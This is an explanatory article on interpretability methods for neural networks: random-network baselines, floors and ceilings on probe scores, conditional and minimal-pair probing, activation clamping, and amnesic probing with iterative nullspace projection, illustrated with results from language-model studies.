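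On the second task, part-of-speech tagging, only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, but much of it comes from the identity of the tokens and is preserved by the random layers.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160m's activations on their names. This time the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45. In the randomised networks this fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained network's last layer scored clearly higher than that. A researcher who compared the trained network only with guessing would have credited its layers with geographical information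 that was mostly already in the embeddings.

### A drug-design model

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a model that builds molecules step by step from known chemical reactions. In this case, the model's training reward was a standard score for drug-likeness. The researchers fitted linear probes for eleven properties to the model's activations for 32,054 molecules, then repeated this with an untrained network of the same design.

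For drug-likeness, the probe's R² was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one. Training raised R² most for a molecule's flexibility, by 0.036, and lowered it slightly for molecular size. Control probes with shuffled labels had scored at chance, so they did not reveal how little training contributed. The network receives the molecule's atoms and bonds as input, and these determine all eleven properties.

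The study used only one random initialisation, so its smaller differences mean little. The main conclusion is still fairly safe, because one untrained network with these probe scores shows that the architecture and inputs are enough to produce them. Training did have an effect, since the trained model generates high-scoring molecules and the untrained one cannot, but these probes did not detect what SynFlowNet learned about building them.

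Averaging over layers can hide differences between a trained network and a random one that a layer-by-layer comparison shows. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) probed the language model Pythia-70M for signs that it had memorised a text. On the paper's measure, the effect averaged 0.323 across layers in the trained network and 0.188 in a random one, so the architecture seemed to account for more than half of it. But the random network's effect peaked at 0.327 at the first layer and disappeared by the sixth, while the trained network's peaked at 0.643 at the fourth.

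### Which weights to randomise

Randomising different parts of a network answers different questions, so a researcher has to choose the baseline to fit the claim:

| Baseline | What a higher score for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training helped somewhere, possibly only in the embeddings |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The trained layers made the property easier to read than random layers would |
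| Random layers, embeddings trained on the probing task | The trained layers contribute something that well-chosen embeddings cannot replace |

Full reinitialisation is the right baseline for testing whether training mattered at all. But a language model's embeddings alone can encode a lot, as with the place names, so a claim about steps computed in the layers needs a baseline that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers. Random layers can degrade the embeddings, though, so the trained network may beat this baseline merely by passing the embeddings on intact. For properties of a single token, comparing the trained layers directly with the embeddings avoids this problem.

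*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) used the third baseline to study whether models represent who did what to whom in a sentence. This baseline is demanding, because Zhong and Andreas reached a median accuracy of 100% on all four of their main tasks, including addition modulo 199, when they trained the embeddings and output map around random layers.

The size of the random weights also matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each active on only a few inputs. They compared trained Pythia models with two kinds of random network, one with the models' original starting weights and one with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On the usual quality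 measures, the matched networks were closer to the trained ones than the networks with starting weights were. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training can greatly change the size of the weights. A baseline that uses the starting weights may therefore exaggerate what the model learned.

### Decodable before training, used afterwards

An untrained baseline cannot show whether a network uses a value. A network that adds two numbers must use their digits, but a linear probe can read those digits from the embeddings just as well before training as after, so the difference in scores is zero.

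Experiments with partly frozen networks confirm that trained networks can rely on random parts. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), models with embeddings frozen at random values still learned modular arithmetic. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze the attention instead, so that each layer mixed the tokens with the same random weights for every input. After they trained the remaining weights, the model reached 100% accuracy on ten-digit addition, compared with 98.58% for an ordinary Transformer. A trained network can therefore do addition using the same kind of random mixing that lets a probe read earlier tokens from an untrained network.

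A large improvement over the untrained baseline can overstate what the network learned. Suppose that in an untrained network only a weak signal of N's three digits reaches the last token, and a probe for ⌊N/16⌋ does poorly there. During training, attention learns to copy the digits there clearly, and the probe's R² rises to nearly 1. Training caused the whole improvement, but the network learned only to copy digits, and the probe still does the division.

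## How can a computed value be told from what the inputs already give away?

To show that a network computed a quotient instead of copying the digits, a researcher has to know how well the inputs alone predict the quotient. The evidence depends on the data set as well as the network, because poorly chosen examples can make almost any intermediate value easy to predict.

### How a data set can produce a high score

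When two digits are added, 45 of the 100 possible pairs produce a carry, so always answering "no carry" is right 55% of the time. An 8 as the first digit produces a carry with eight of the ten possible second digits, and a 2 with only two, so choosing the likelier outcome for each first digit is right for 75% of pairs. If a researcher generates only problems in which both digits are below 5 or both are at least 5, the carry depends entirely on whether the first digit is at least 5, and a probe on an activation that encodes only that digit scores 100%.

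*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested such correlated labels. The researchers trained text classifiers that did not use a certain concept, then probed their activations for it. The probes could still predict the concept, and their accuracy rose as the researchers strengthened its correlation with the label the classifiers had learned. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept.

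Having few distinct inputs causes a different problem. Suppose 10,000 base-conversion prompts use the bases 2 to 30 and the digit positions 0, 1 and 2. They contain only 29 × 3 = 87 combinations, so an activation that depends only on base and position takes just 87 values. If the activation has 256 coordinates and these values are linearly independent, a linear regression can fit any 87 numbers exactly, whether they are the powers B^D or random. With a random split, nearly every combination occurs in both the training and test sets, so the held-out R² is about 1 in both cases.

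Cover's theorem gives the corresponding limit for yes-or-no labels. According to *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a linear classifier can separate, on average, about twice as many randomly labelled points as there are coordinates. With 256 coordinates, that is about 512 distinct points, however many prompts the data set contains. A control task with one random label per combination, or a test on combinations held out of the probe's training, would reveal the problem.

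Random splits rarely leave any value of N out of the training set. If each of 100 values of N appears in ten prompts, and a random fifth of the 1,000 prompts goes into the test set, the probability that all ten prompts for a given N end up there is about 0.2¹⁰, or one in ten million. Almost every N in the test set therefore also appears in the training set, so the probe can recognise it.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured how the train-test split affects the scores of probes that detect hallucinations, using a data set with several questions about each person. The scores are AUROCs, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. An MLP probe on a Llama model scored 0.765 when the researchers kept each person's questions on one side of the split, and 0.904 when they split the same questions at random. For a Mistral model,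 the score rose from 0.681 to 0.867.

Overlap between training and test data can also push a probe's score below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the data consisted of pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test set, where the probe wrongly gave it its partner's label. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, and splitting by pair raised it to 56%. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports two probes that used the same collection of pairs. One scored 21.75% for the same reason, and the other scored 84.5% because its test set contained training comparisons with the order reversed. The remedy is to split the data by whatever unit generated the rows, such as the pair, the person or the value of N.

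A harder test uses values outside the probe's training range. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) trained probes on word embeddings to find the largest number in a list, then tested them on numbers larger or smaller than any in training. Accuracy was lower than on unseen numbers within the range. Lower accuracy alone is weak evidence about the network, though, because a probe can fit a curve that works only within its training range.

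### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Even with a careful split, a score needs something to compare it with. Garg proposed two reference points. Let T be the probe's target, O a restricted set of inputs that the researcher chooses, and I everything that the network receives. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variance in T that remains for someone who knows O, and E averages it over the data. The floor is thus the best R² that any predictor could achieve from O, and the ceiling is the best it could achieve from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom. If a probe on activation H has a score of R_H², the share of the headroom that it recovers is

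U = (R_H² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In the carry example with all 100 pairs, let O be the first digit and I both digits. If a carry counts as 1 and no carry as 0, the variance of the carry is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Knowing the first digit leaves an average variance of 0.165, so the floor is 1 − 0.165/0.2475 = 1/3. The ceiling is 1, because the two digits determine the carry. A probe with an R² of 0.6 recovers (0.6 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 40% of the headroom. A probe can score below the floor, for instance if the activation no longer encodes the first digit.

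Garg tested the method on Transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Each study i has a reported effect xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the study's own uncertainty. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² that is not given to the network. Each study should get the weight 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from the spread of the reported effects. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. O was the list of sampling variances, and I contained both those variances and the reported effects.

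Garg then changed the data so that most of the uncertainty came from sampling instead of real differences between studies. These are the results for the largest network, with about 794,000 parameters:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

With noisier studies, the reported effects contain less information about τ², and no predictor could have achieved an R² above 0.47. This maximum fell even further than the network's R², which dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The network's activations contained about the same share of the available information as before, so the drop in R² doesn't show that its representation failed, even though its prediction error rose twelvefold.

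This does not mean the network handled the shift well. On the original data, its error was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that is given τ². On the shifted data, its error was about twice the ideal estimator's. Some of that gap was unavoidable because τ² had become harder to infer, but the probe cannot show how much.

Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises. If τ² were much smaller than every σᵢ², the weights would depend almost entirely on the sampling variances, and a probe could score close to 1 even if the activations contained no information about τ². Garg proved that headroom disappears either when the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, as here, or when the data hardly reveal that quantity.

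### What the wording gives away

Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models, using only the text of their inputs. For place names, a model learned to predict coordinates from short runs of letters. For statements and conversations, it used words and runs of letters. Neither had access to a language model. The published probes read activations from various sizes of Llama 2:

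| What the probe predicts | Floor from text | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the US (R²) | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| User's age (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
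| User's gender (accuracy) | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| User's education (accuracy) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| User's socioeconomic status (accuracy) | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The spelling of a place's name predicts a surprising amount about where it is, but the probes for world and US places did better, achieving 63% to 77% of the improvement still possible over spelling alone. In New York City, where names often contain a borough or a street number, the probes did no better than spelling, within the margin of error.

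When statements compared two numbers, their wording alone predicted whether they were true with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on such statements proves little. Testing on a different kind of statement removed this shortcut. Wording patterns learned from number comparisons were useless for judging whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly into English, but a probe trained on the comparisons still judged 97% of the translations correctly.

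The user probes could not have shown much on this data, because the conversations were written by language models playing users with particular attributes and were full of clues to those attributes. A text classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on those by Llama 2, which suggests that some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the text. Llama 2 may well represent its users' demographics, but testing this would require conversations that reveal them less plainly.

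These floors are estimates, and a better text classifier could raise them. Garg could not estimate the ceilings for places, truth and users, so the calculation assumes they are 1, which lowers U. The raw comparisons are easier to trust than the exact shares.

In other studies, the strength of the evidence from a probe depended on the test set. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), counts of 725 words recovered the test labels with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high probe score would have meant little. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities a query requires on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were 79.1% accurate, while three text-based classifiers reached about 62%, so the probes evidently used information in the activations that those classifiers did not get from the text.

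### Conditional probing

Subtracting one probe's score from another's can miss what an activation adds. Suppose the baseline contains the first of two digits and the activation contains only the second. Each predicts the carry with 75% accuracy, so the difference and U are both zero. Together they predict it perfectly, because a carry occurs whenever the digits add up to at least 10, and a linear classifier can check this.

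Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing for such cases. They train one probe on the baseline B joined to the activation H, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, and subtract:

gain = score([B; H]) − score([B; 0]).

In the example, the gain is 100 − 75 = 25 percentage points. In ELMo, the second recurrent layer had 0.04 bits less usable information about parts of speech than the first when each layer was compared separately with the word embeddings. The difference fell to 0.02 bits when both probes also received the embeddings, so the embeddings already provided half of the information that seemed to be lost.

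The gain still has to be compared with the headroom, which is the largest gain possible. In Garg's meta-analysis, which used linear probes throughout, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 after the shift, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The drop in gain looks like the same loss of representation as before, but the gain was roughly 0.95 of the headroom in both cases.

A positive gain does not show that the network computed anything. In the carry example, the activation added 25 points but contained only a copy of the second digit. To rule out copies, the baseline must include every input that the target depends on. But those inputs determine an algorithmic intermediate, so an unrestricted predictor could already recover it perfectly from them, and the activation could add nothing. The predictor must therefore be restricted as well, as Merin (2026) did for arithmetic in language models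 in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*

### A digit that ordinary probes miss

Merin began with a value that needs no computation, a digit copied from the question. The experiments used two ordinary Transformers, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, and two looped ones, Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B, which pass their activations through the same layers up to four times. All four models represent each digit as one token. The prompts were school-level word problems ending in "Answer:", and the probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, where researchers often look for intermediate results.

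An ordinary probe sees many different questions and has to name a certain digit in each. For comparison, Merin made families of ten prompts that were identical except for the last digit of one number. Any two prompts in a family are a minimal pair, because they differ in a single token. The activation for question q and digit d is, roughly,

h(q, d) = c(q) + e(d),

where c depends on the rest of the question and e on the digit. Averaging over the ten prompts gives c(q) plus the average of e. Subtracting that average from each activation removes c(q) and leaves only the part due to the digit. Merin then trained the same kind of linear classifier on these differences and tested it on questions that it had not seen. Guessing gives 0.10:

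| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe, same questions | Ordinary probe, many more questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 (average) | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 (average) | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 (average) | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.52 |

The last column gives the best result with 5,249 training questions for the smaller model of each type and 45,249 for the larger. The 0.52 came from Qwen2.5-7B's final layer, and no other layer of that model exceeded 0.29. The digit was clearly present, but the ordinary probe mostly failed to find it. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten versions of a question differed only 5% to 7% as much as different questions did, and questions varied strongly along the directions that encode the digit.

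The comparison is not entirely even because the minimal-pair probe uses all ten versions of each test question, so it can test whether a digit is present but cannot read one from a new prompt. Still, subtracting only one other version gave accuracies of 0.65 to 0.90. A failed ordinary probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent, at least when the prompts differ in more than their numbers.

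The same experiment also weakens the evidence from successful probes. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 benches to the problems, and minimal pairs recovered the last digit of the number of benches with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 in Ouro-1.4B. When the sentence mentioned red benches, minimal pairs also recovered the colour almost perfectly. Every token that Merin varied was detectable at the position where the answer begins, so a probe there could draw on any input.

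This is a particular worry for studies of bare arithmetic. On prompts such as "What is 247 plus 580?", which differ only in their numbers, an ordinary probe read the last digits of both numbers with an accuracy of at least 0.96. Most experiments on small Transformers trained for arithmetic use prompts of this type, so a probe for an intermediate value can use the inputs, which are also easy to decode from the activations.

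### More than copies

To test for a computed value, Merin varied two digits, a and b, together and kept the rest of the question fixed. If an activation contains only separate copies of a and b, as with the digit embeddings of an untrained network, a linear probe on it can compute only a function of a plus a function of b. A linear probe on one-hot codes, which represent each digit as ten numbers with a 1 in that digit's place and 0 elsewhere, can compute every such sum. So a linear probe on the copies cannot beat the best linear probe on the one-hot codes, however the network encodes the copies.

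Merin calls that probe's accuracy the copy ceiling. Despite the name, it serves the same purpose as Garg's floor, since a score has to exceed it to count as evidence. It is the baseline of a conditional probe with all the inputs included. It is also stricter than regressing the target on the raw numbers, because one-hot codes allow for any function of each input. Darade and Thorat used that regression for base conversion and got R² values between 0.25 and 0.50.

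The copy ceiling shows which targets are worth probing. For ⌊N/16⌋, with N split into three digits, the ceiling is nearly 1, so no probe score can show that the network did the division. For the remainder, the best sum of functions of the digits has an R² of only about 0.02, so copied digits alone could not produce a high probe score. The last digit of a + b is another good target. Its copy ceiling is 0.10, the same as guessing, because knowing either digit alone doesn't help predict it.

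In Ouro-1.4B, a probe read the last digit of the sum in bare additions with 0.71 accuracy before the model started to answer. This is far above the copy ceiling and looks like a computed sum. In a second study, Merin compared the score for a + b with the score for a − b, which the problem never needed. Both used remainders after division by 5, because a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd, and a probe could otherwise exploit this. The sum scored 0.37 above its copy ceiling and the difference scored 0.46 above its own, so the activation combined the two digits, but not specifically into their sum.

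Random layers can also combine the inputs, so a probe score above the copy ceiling shows that the network has combined them, but not which operation it performed.

### Swapping the operation

Merin's next test uses pairs of problems that differ only in the operation. In one version a friend "gave her 13 more stickers", so the first step is a + b, and in the other the friend "took 13 of her stickers", so it is a − b. If the activation contains the result of this step, the sum should stand out in the plus problems and the difference in the minus problems. A generic mixture should make the same combination stand out in both.

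Let D₊ be the score for a + b minus the score for a − b on plus problems, and D₋ the score for a − b minus the score for a + b on minus problems. The test statistic is

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2.

If the activations always make differences easier to read, D₊ falls and D₋ rises by the same amount, so this preference cancels out.

The original version of the test scored probe accuracy, and it failed on a case where the answer was known. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step problems and examined the activation one token before the model wrote the result of the first step. The model wrote the right result in 91% of cases, so the activation had to contain it. The probe decoded the operands' combination well above the copy ceiling, but the value of I was only 0.017, too small to pass.

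The correct operation could not raise probe accuracy, because almost everything was already readable. Probes for the operands' sum and difference scored 0.99 to 1.00, and so did probes for four random functions of the two operands. When an activation has a recognisable code for each pair of operands, a linear classifier can attach any label to each pair, as it can to a number that is a single token.

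Merin therefore measured a share of variance instead of accuracy. A regression first removes everything in the activations that copies of the inputs can explain. The researcher then groups the activations by the value of the target, such as a + b, and calculates what fraction of the remaining variance lies between the groups. Even when accuracy is 1.00 for two targets, the share is large for one that dominates the activation and small for one that a probe can barely disentangle.

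A threshold is still necessary, because mixtures can favour the right operation by accident. Merin generated 420 sets of artificial activations that contained copies and generic mixtures of the inputs but no term for the sum or difference. For each set, Merin divided I by the share of the result that the problem needed, averaged over plus and minus problems. The largest ratio was 0.19. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to get a threshold of 0.30, which none of another 420 artificial sets reached.

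On new problems, the revised test gave ratios of 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 for Mistral-7B when the model was about to write the result. Mistral replaced a smaller Qwen model that had answered too few problems correctly to be usable. Three tokens before the result, the test was inconclusive, even though the model went on to write the right number. In small Transformers trained from scratch, it was positive wherever the value was present, including places where nothing used it, and it gave one false alarm in 270 artificial sets. A pass is therefore evidence that a value is present, but a separate test is needed to show that the model uses it.

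### Clamping a value

The test for use changes the activation while the model is running. Merin calls it a clamp, and it is a form of activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another. Let h be the activation for one problem, h′ the activation for a partner problem with a different intermediate value, and U a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the value's directions. (This matrix is unrelated to Garg's U.) The clamp replaces h with

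h + UUᵀ(h′ − h).

The clamp changes only the part of h along those directions. If the model uses the value, its output should change to match the partner's value. Merin counted a value as used if the clamp produced this change at least 10 percentage points more often than a clamp along random directions, and as unused if the difference was clearly below 2 points.

The directions for a computed value can overlap with those for its inputs, so a clamp can change the output by changing a copied digit. Merin saw this in problems where Qwen2.5-7B had to work out b from two digits and then write it. A clamp on b's directions, applied at the second of those digits, changed the written b in 30% of pairs. After Merin removed the copied digit's directions from the clamp, it changed b in 2% of pairs. Clamping the copied digit's directions alone changed b in 96%.

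Removing the copy can also make the clamp miss a value that the model does use. In five small Transformers, Merin removed the directions of two operands, which left only 26% to 44% of the intermediate value's directions. The clamp then detected the value in only three models. In another, it classified the value as unused, although the uncorrected clamp changed the answer in 97% of pairs. With milder corrections, the clamp detected the value in all five. A negative result is therefore weak evidence without a test on a known value of similar strength.

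The clearest test of this kind used geography. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to find the country first, but never writes it. Merin used 1,038 cities from 25 countries and compared two positions:

| | City's last token | Prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading the country | 0.94 to 0.96 from layer 8 | 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 |
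| Clamping the country gives the other country's capital | 79% | 0% |
| Replacing the whole activation does so | 85% | 0% |

The clamps acted after layers 8, 12 and 16. A probe would have found the country with about the same accuracy at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but the model used it only at the city's name. Even replacing the whole activation at the end of the prompt had no effect up to layer 20. By layer 24, the same replacement changed every answer because the activation there already contained the capital.

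This control is strong evidence that the clamp can distinguish a value the model uses from one that is merely readable. However, the country is a strong signal that barely overlaps with the copied name, so the experiment does not show that the clamp would detect a weak signal.

### An unresolved sum in Ouro

Researchers hope that the repeated passes in looped models serve as hidden steps of reasoning, so these models are a natural place to look for weak intermediate values. Merin gave Ouro-1.4B problems of the form a + b − c, such as 30 stickers plus 30 more, minus 13. The model answers directly, without writing a + b. Merin supplied the first digit of the answer and examined the activation the model uses to predict the second digit.

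These are the shares of the remaining variance that the sum and difference explained, after removing copies of the inputs and the answer's digit:

| | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Plus problems | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Minus problems | 0.001 | 0.008 |

D₊ is 0.002 and D₋ is 0.007, so I is 0.0045. N is the average of 0.006 and 0.008, or 0.007. The ratio I/N is about 0.64 from these rounded figures and 0.63 from the exact ones, well above the threshold of 0.30. It stayed above a recalculated threshold when Merin also removed the carry and borrow. The activation therefore contains something that varies with the operation, beyond what copies or generic mixing explain.

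The signal is small, however, accounting for less than 1% of the remaining variance, compared with 11% to 15% where a model is about to write the value. It is also ambiguous, because a + b equals the answer plus c. In the stickers problem, the answer is 47 and c is 13. Their last digits, 7 and 3, add up to 10, which ends in 0, as does 30 + 30. A probe therefore can't distinguish an activation that contains a + b from one that contains the answer mixed with a copy of c, whatever labels are chosen for it.

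Clamping left it unclear whether Ouro uses the sum a + b. Changing the answer's directions through the first three loops altered the digit that Ouro wrote in 91% of pairs, so the method works at this position. Changing the directions for a + b altered the digit in about 4% of pairs, against 0.3% for random directions. Merin's original rule classified the sum as unused because clamping a − b had a slightly larger effect. Later tests on small Transformers showed that this was a poor comparison, because clamping the wrong combination often changed the answer even when the model definitely used the right one. Compared with random directions alone, the effect of clamping a + b is clearly above zero but well below the 10-point threshold. These clamps also left the copied digits in, which could explain part of this result.

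Merin also looked for a running total earlier in the question, at the end of the sentence that gives b. The operation swap was inconclusive there, and replacing the entire activation changed the answer in only 0.1% of pairs. Replacing the activation at b's token changed it in 91%. Ouro seems to take b directly from that token, so these results don't show where, or whether, it computes the sum.

### Re-testing a claim about early answers

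The same methods apply to claims that a model has not computed something. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used linear probes on problems such as a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3, and concluded that models compute b only while writing their reasoning. The researchers set a criterion of 90% accuracy. The probes predicted b with about 51% accuracy before the written reasoning and 95% to 100% accuracy within it.

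When Merin repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of probe decoded one of the two digits that make up b with an accuracy of only 0.59 at the last token of the prompt, although that digit could be recovered perfectly using minimal pairs. The 90% criterion would therefore have classified a digit from the question as absent, so failing to meet it does not show that b is absent either.

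For a better test, Merin had the model answer directly and compared problems with the same answer but different values of b, such as 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. If the model carries b forward as a separate value, putting the second problem's activations into the first should make it add 1 and 4 and answer 5, which is the answer to neither problem. Merin replaced the activations at every layer for all five tokens between b's equation and the token before the answer. The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. The same replacement at a digit token in b's equation produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

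This supports the original conclusion that the model does not work out b early and carry it forward, though only for direct answers in one model. Replacing the same five tokens in problems with different answers produced the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs, mostly through the "=" sign just before the answer. The model may start forming the final answer slightly before writing it. For problems with written reasoning, Merin's tests could not determine whether the model had b beforehand.

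## What is amnesic probing, and what did it find?

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a piece of information by erasing it and measuring how the output changes. The test is useful because networks often encode information they do not use. In Merin's test with capital cities, for example, a probe could read the country from the activations at the end of the prompt, but the country information there had no effect on the model's answer.

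### Encoding without a need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a chosen property was useless for the task. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They took MultiNLI, a collection with about 393,000 training pairs, and kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network with the task. They trained one network on the 69,652 remaining pairs and another on a random sample of the same size from all of MultiNLI, then fitted probes for tense to both. They did the same for whether the subject and the object are singular.

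None of these networks was a Transformer. The figures below are for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations. The probes were small MLPs, and guessing gives 50%:

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
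| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes could not succeed by memorising words, because the relevant verbs and nouns in their test sentences did not occur in their training sentences. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which both networks took from earlier training on other text. When the networks started from random embeddings, accuracy for tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1%. The filter's automatic tense labels matched the reference labels only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses probably got through. Still, a few such sentences seem unlikely to have made the two columns so similar.

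An artificial task avoids both problems. Ravichander and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether two strings of a's and b's start with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, which the network solved perfectly, but a probe could still predict from the network's activations whether a string contained a c, with 90.3% accuracy compared with 50.2% for guessing.

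They then tried to train the network to hide the letter c from a second classifier. At every setting, a new probe still detected the letter with at least 94.5% accuracy. Even if this had worked, it would not have shown what the original network relied on, because retraining produces a different network.

Training can also lead language models to encode information that looks useless. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained small Transformers on sequences that began with random tokens and continued with whichever token had been most frequent so far. Tracking the most frequent token does not help predict the random ones, but probes could decode it during the random part. The researchers traced this to two effects. Errors at later positions send a training signal back through attention, so training favors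 computing information early if later positions will use it. All positions also share the same weights, so a computation that is useful at one position tends to happen at others. Probes did much worse when the researchers blocked both effects.

### Erase, rerun and compare

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test that leaves the network's weights alone. It has four steps:

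1. Fit a linear probe for the property to the activations at some layer. If it does no better than always choosing the most common label, there is nothing to erase.
2. Find the directions in activation space that predict the property, and remove them from the activations.
3. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations.
4. Compare the output with the original output.

For the second step they used iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove information such as gender from representations of text. The nullspace of a linear classifier's weight matrix W is the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. Inside it, the classifier gives every activation the same scores, so it cannot tell them apart. INLP repeats the following loop:

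1. Train a linear classifier W to predict the label from the activations.
2. Calculate the matrix P that projects onto the nullspace of W.
3. Replace each activation x with Px.
4. Train a new classifier on the result. Stop if it is close to the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, and otherwise return to step 2.

Elazar and colleagues stopped when the classifier came within one percentage point of that accuracy on held-out data.

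If W has a single row w, the projection is

Px = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w.

This subtracts the part of x that lies along w and leaves the part at right angles to w unchanged. Px is the closest point to x where the classifier's score, its dot product with w, is zero.

Here is one projection in two dimensions. A classifier for singular and plural nouns has the weights w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25. A plural noun at (4, 2) scores 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20, and a singular noun at (−1, −3) scores −15. The projection moves them to

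(4, 2) − (20/25)(3, 4) = (1.6, −1.2)

(−1, −3) + (15/25)(3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6).

Both points now score zero, for example 3 × 1.6 − 4 × 1.2 = 0, so this classifier can no longer separate them. But they are still different points on the line through the origin at right angles to w. If plural nouns tend to lie further along that line than singular ones, a new classifier can use that difference, which is why INLP needs more than one round. A second projection in this example would move every noun to (0, 0), erasing grammatical number along with everything else. With hundreds of coordinates, more directions remain, but each round still removes at least one, and up to one per label if W has several rows.

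INLP removes only the information that linear classifiers can find. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to embeddings of words associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP was still 85.0% accurate.

### Two controls

Removing hundreds of directions from an activation is likely to lower the network's performance whatever those directions encode. The random-direction control measures this effect by removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. If performance drops as much as it did after the erasure, the experiment provides no evidence that the network used the property.

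The other worry is that INLP removes information that merely correlates with the property. A word's grammatical role, for instance, is related to its position in the sentence, so erasing the role may also erase some information about position. In the restoration control, Elazar and colleagues gave the true label back by adding 32 numbers to each erased activation, with a different set for each label, and trained a new output layer on the result. If performance returns to its original level, the missing label is enough to account for the damage; otherwise, the erasure removed something else that mattered.

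Passing this control is weaker evidence than failing it, because the new output layer may learn to compensate for other losses. Adding the labels and retraining without erasure raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so some of the improvement comes from the control itself.

The paper calls this the selectivity control, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Elazar and colleagues considered Hewitt and Liang's random word labels unsuitable as a control here. To erase such labels, INLP has to remove information that distinguishes words from one another, which a model needs to predict words.

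### BERT with the words visible

The main experiments used the smaller standard version of BERT, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates per activation. In the first one, BERT could see every word in a sentence and had to output each of those words from its last layer. Its original accuracy of about 94% therefore measures how well it reproduces words it has already seen. Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from the last layer, one at a time. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object, and named-entity labels mark names of people, places and so on. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

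| Property (number of labels) | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After removing random directions | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency (41) | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
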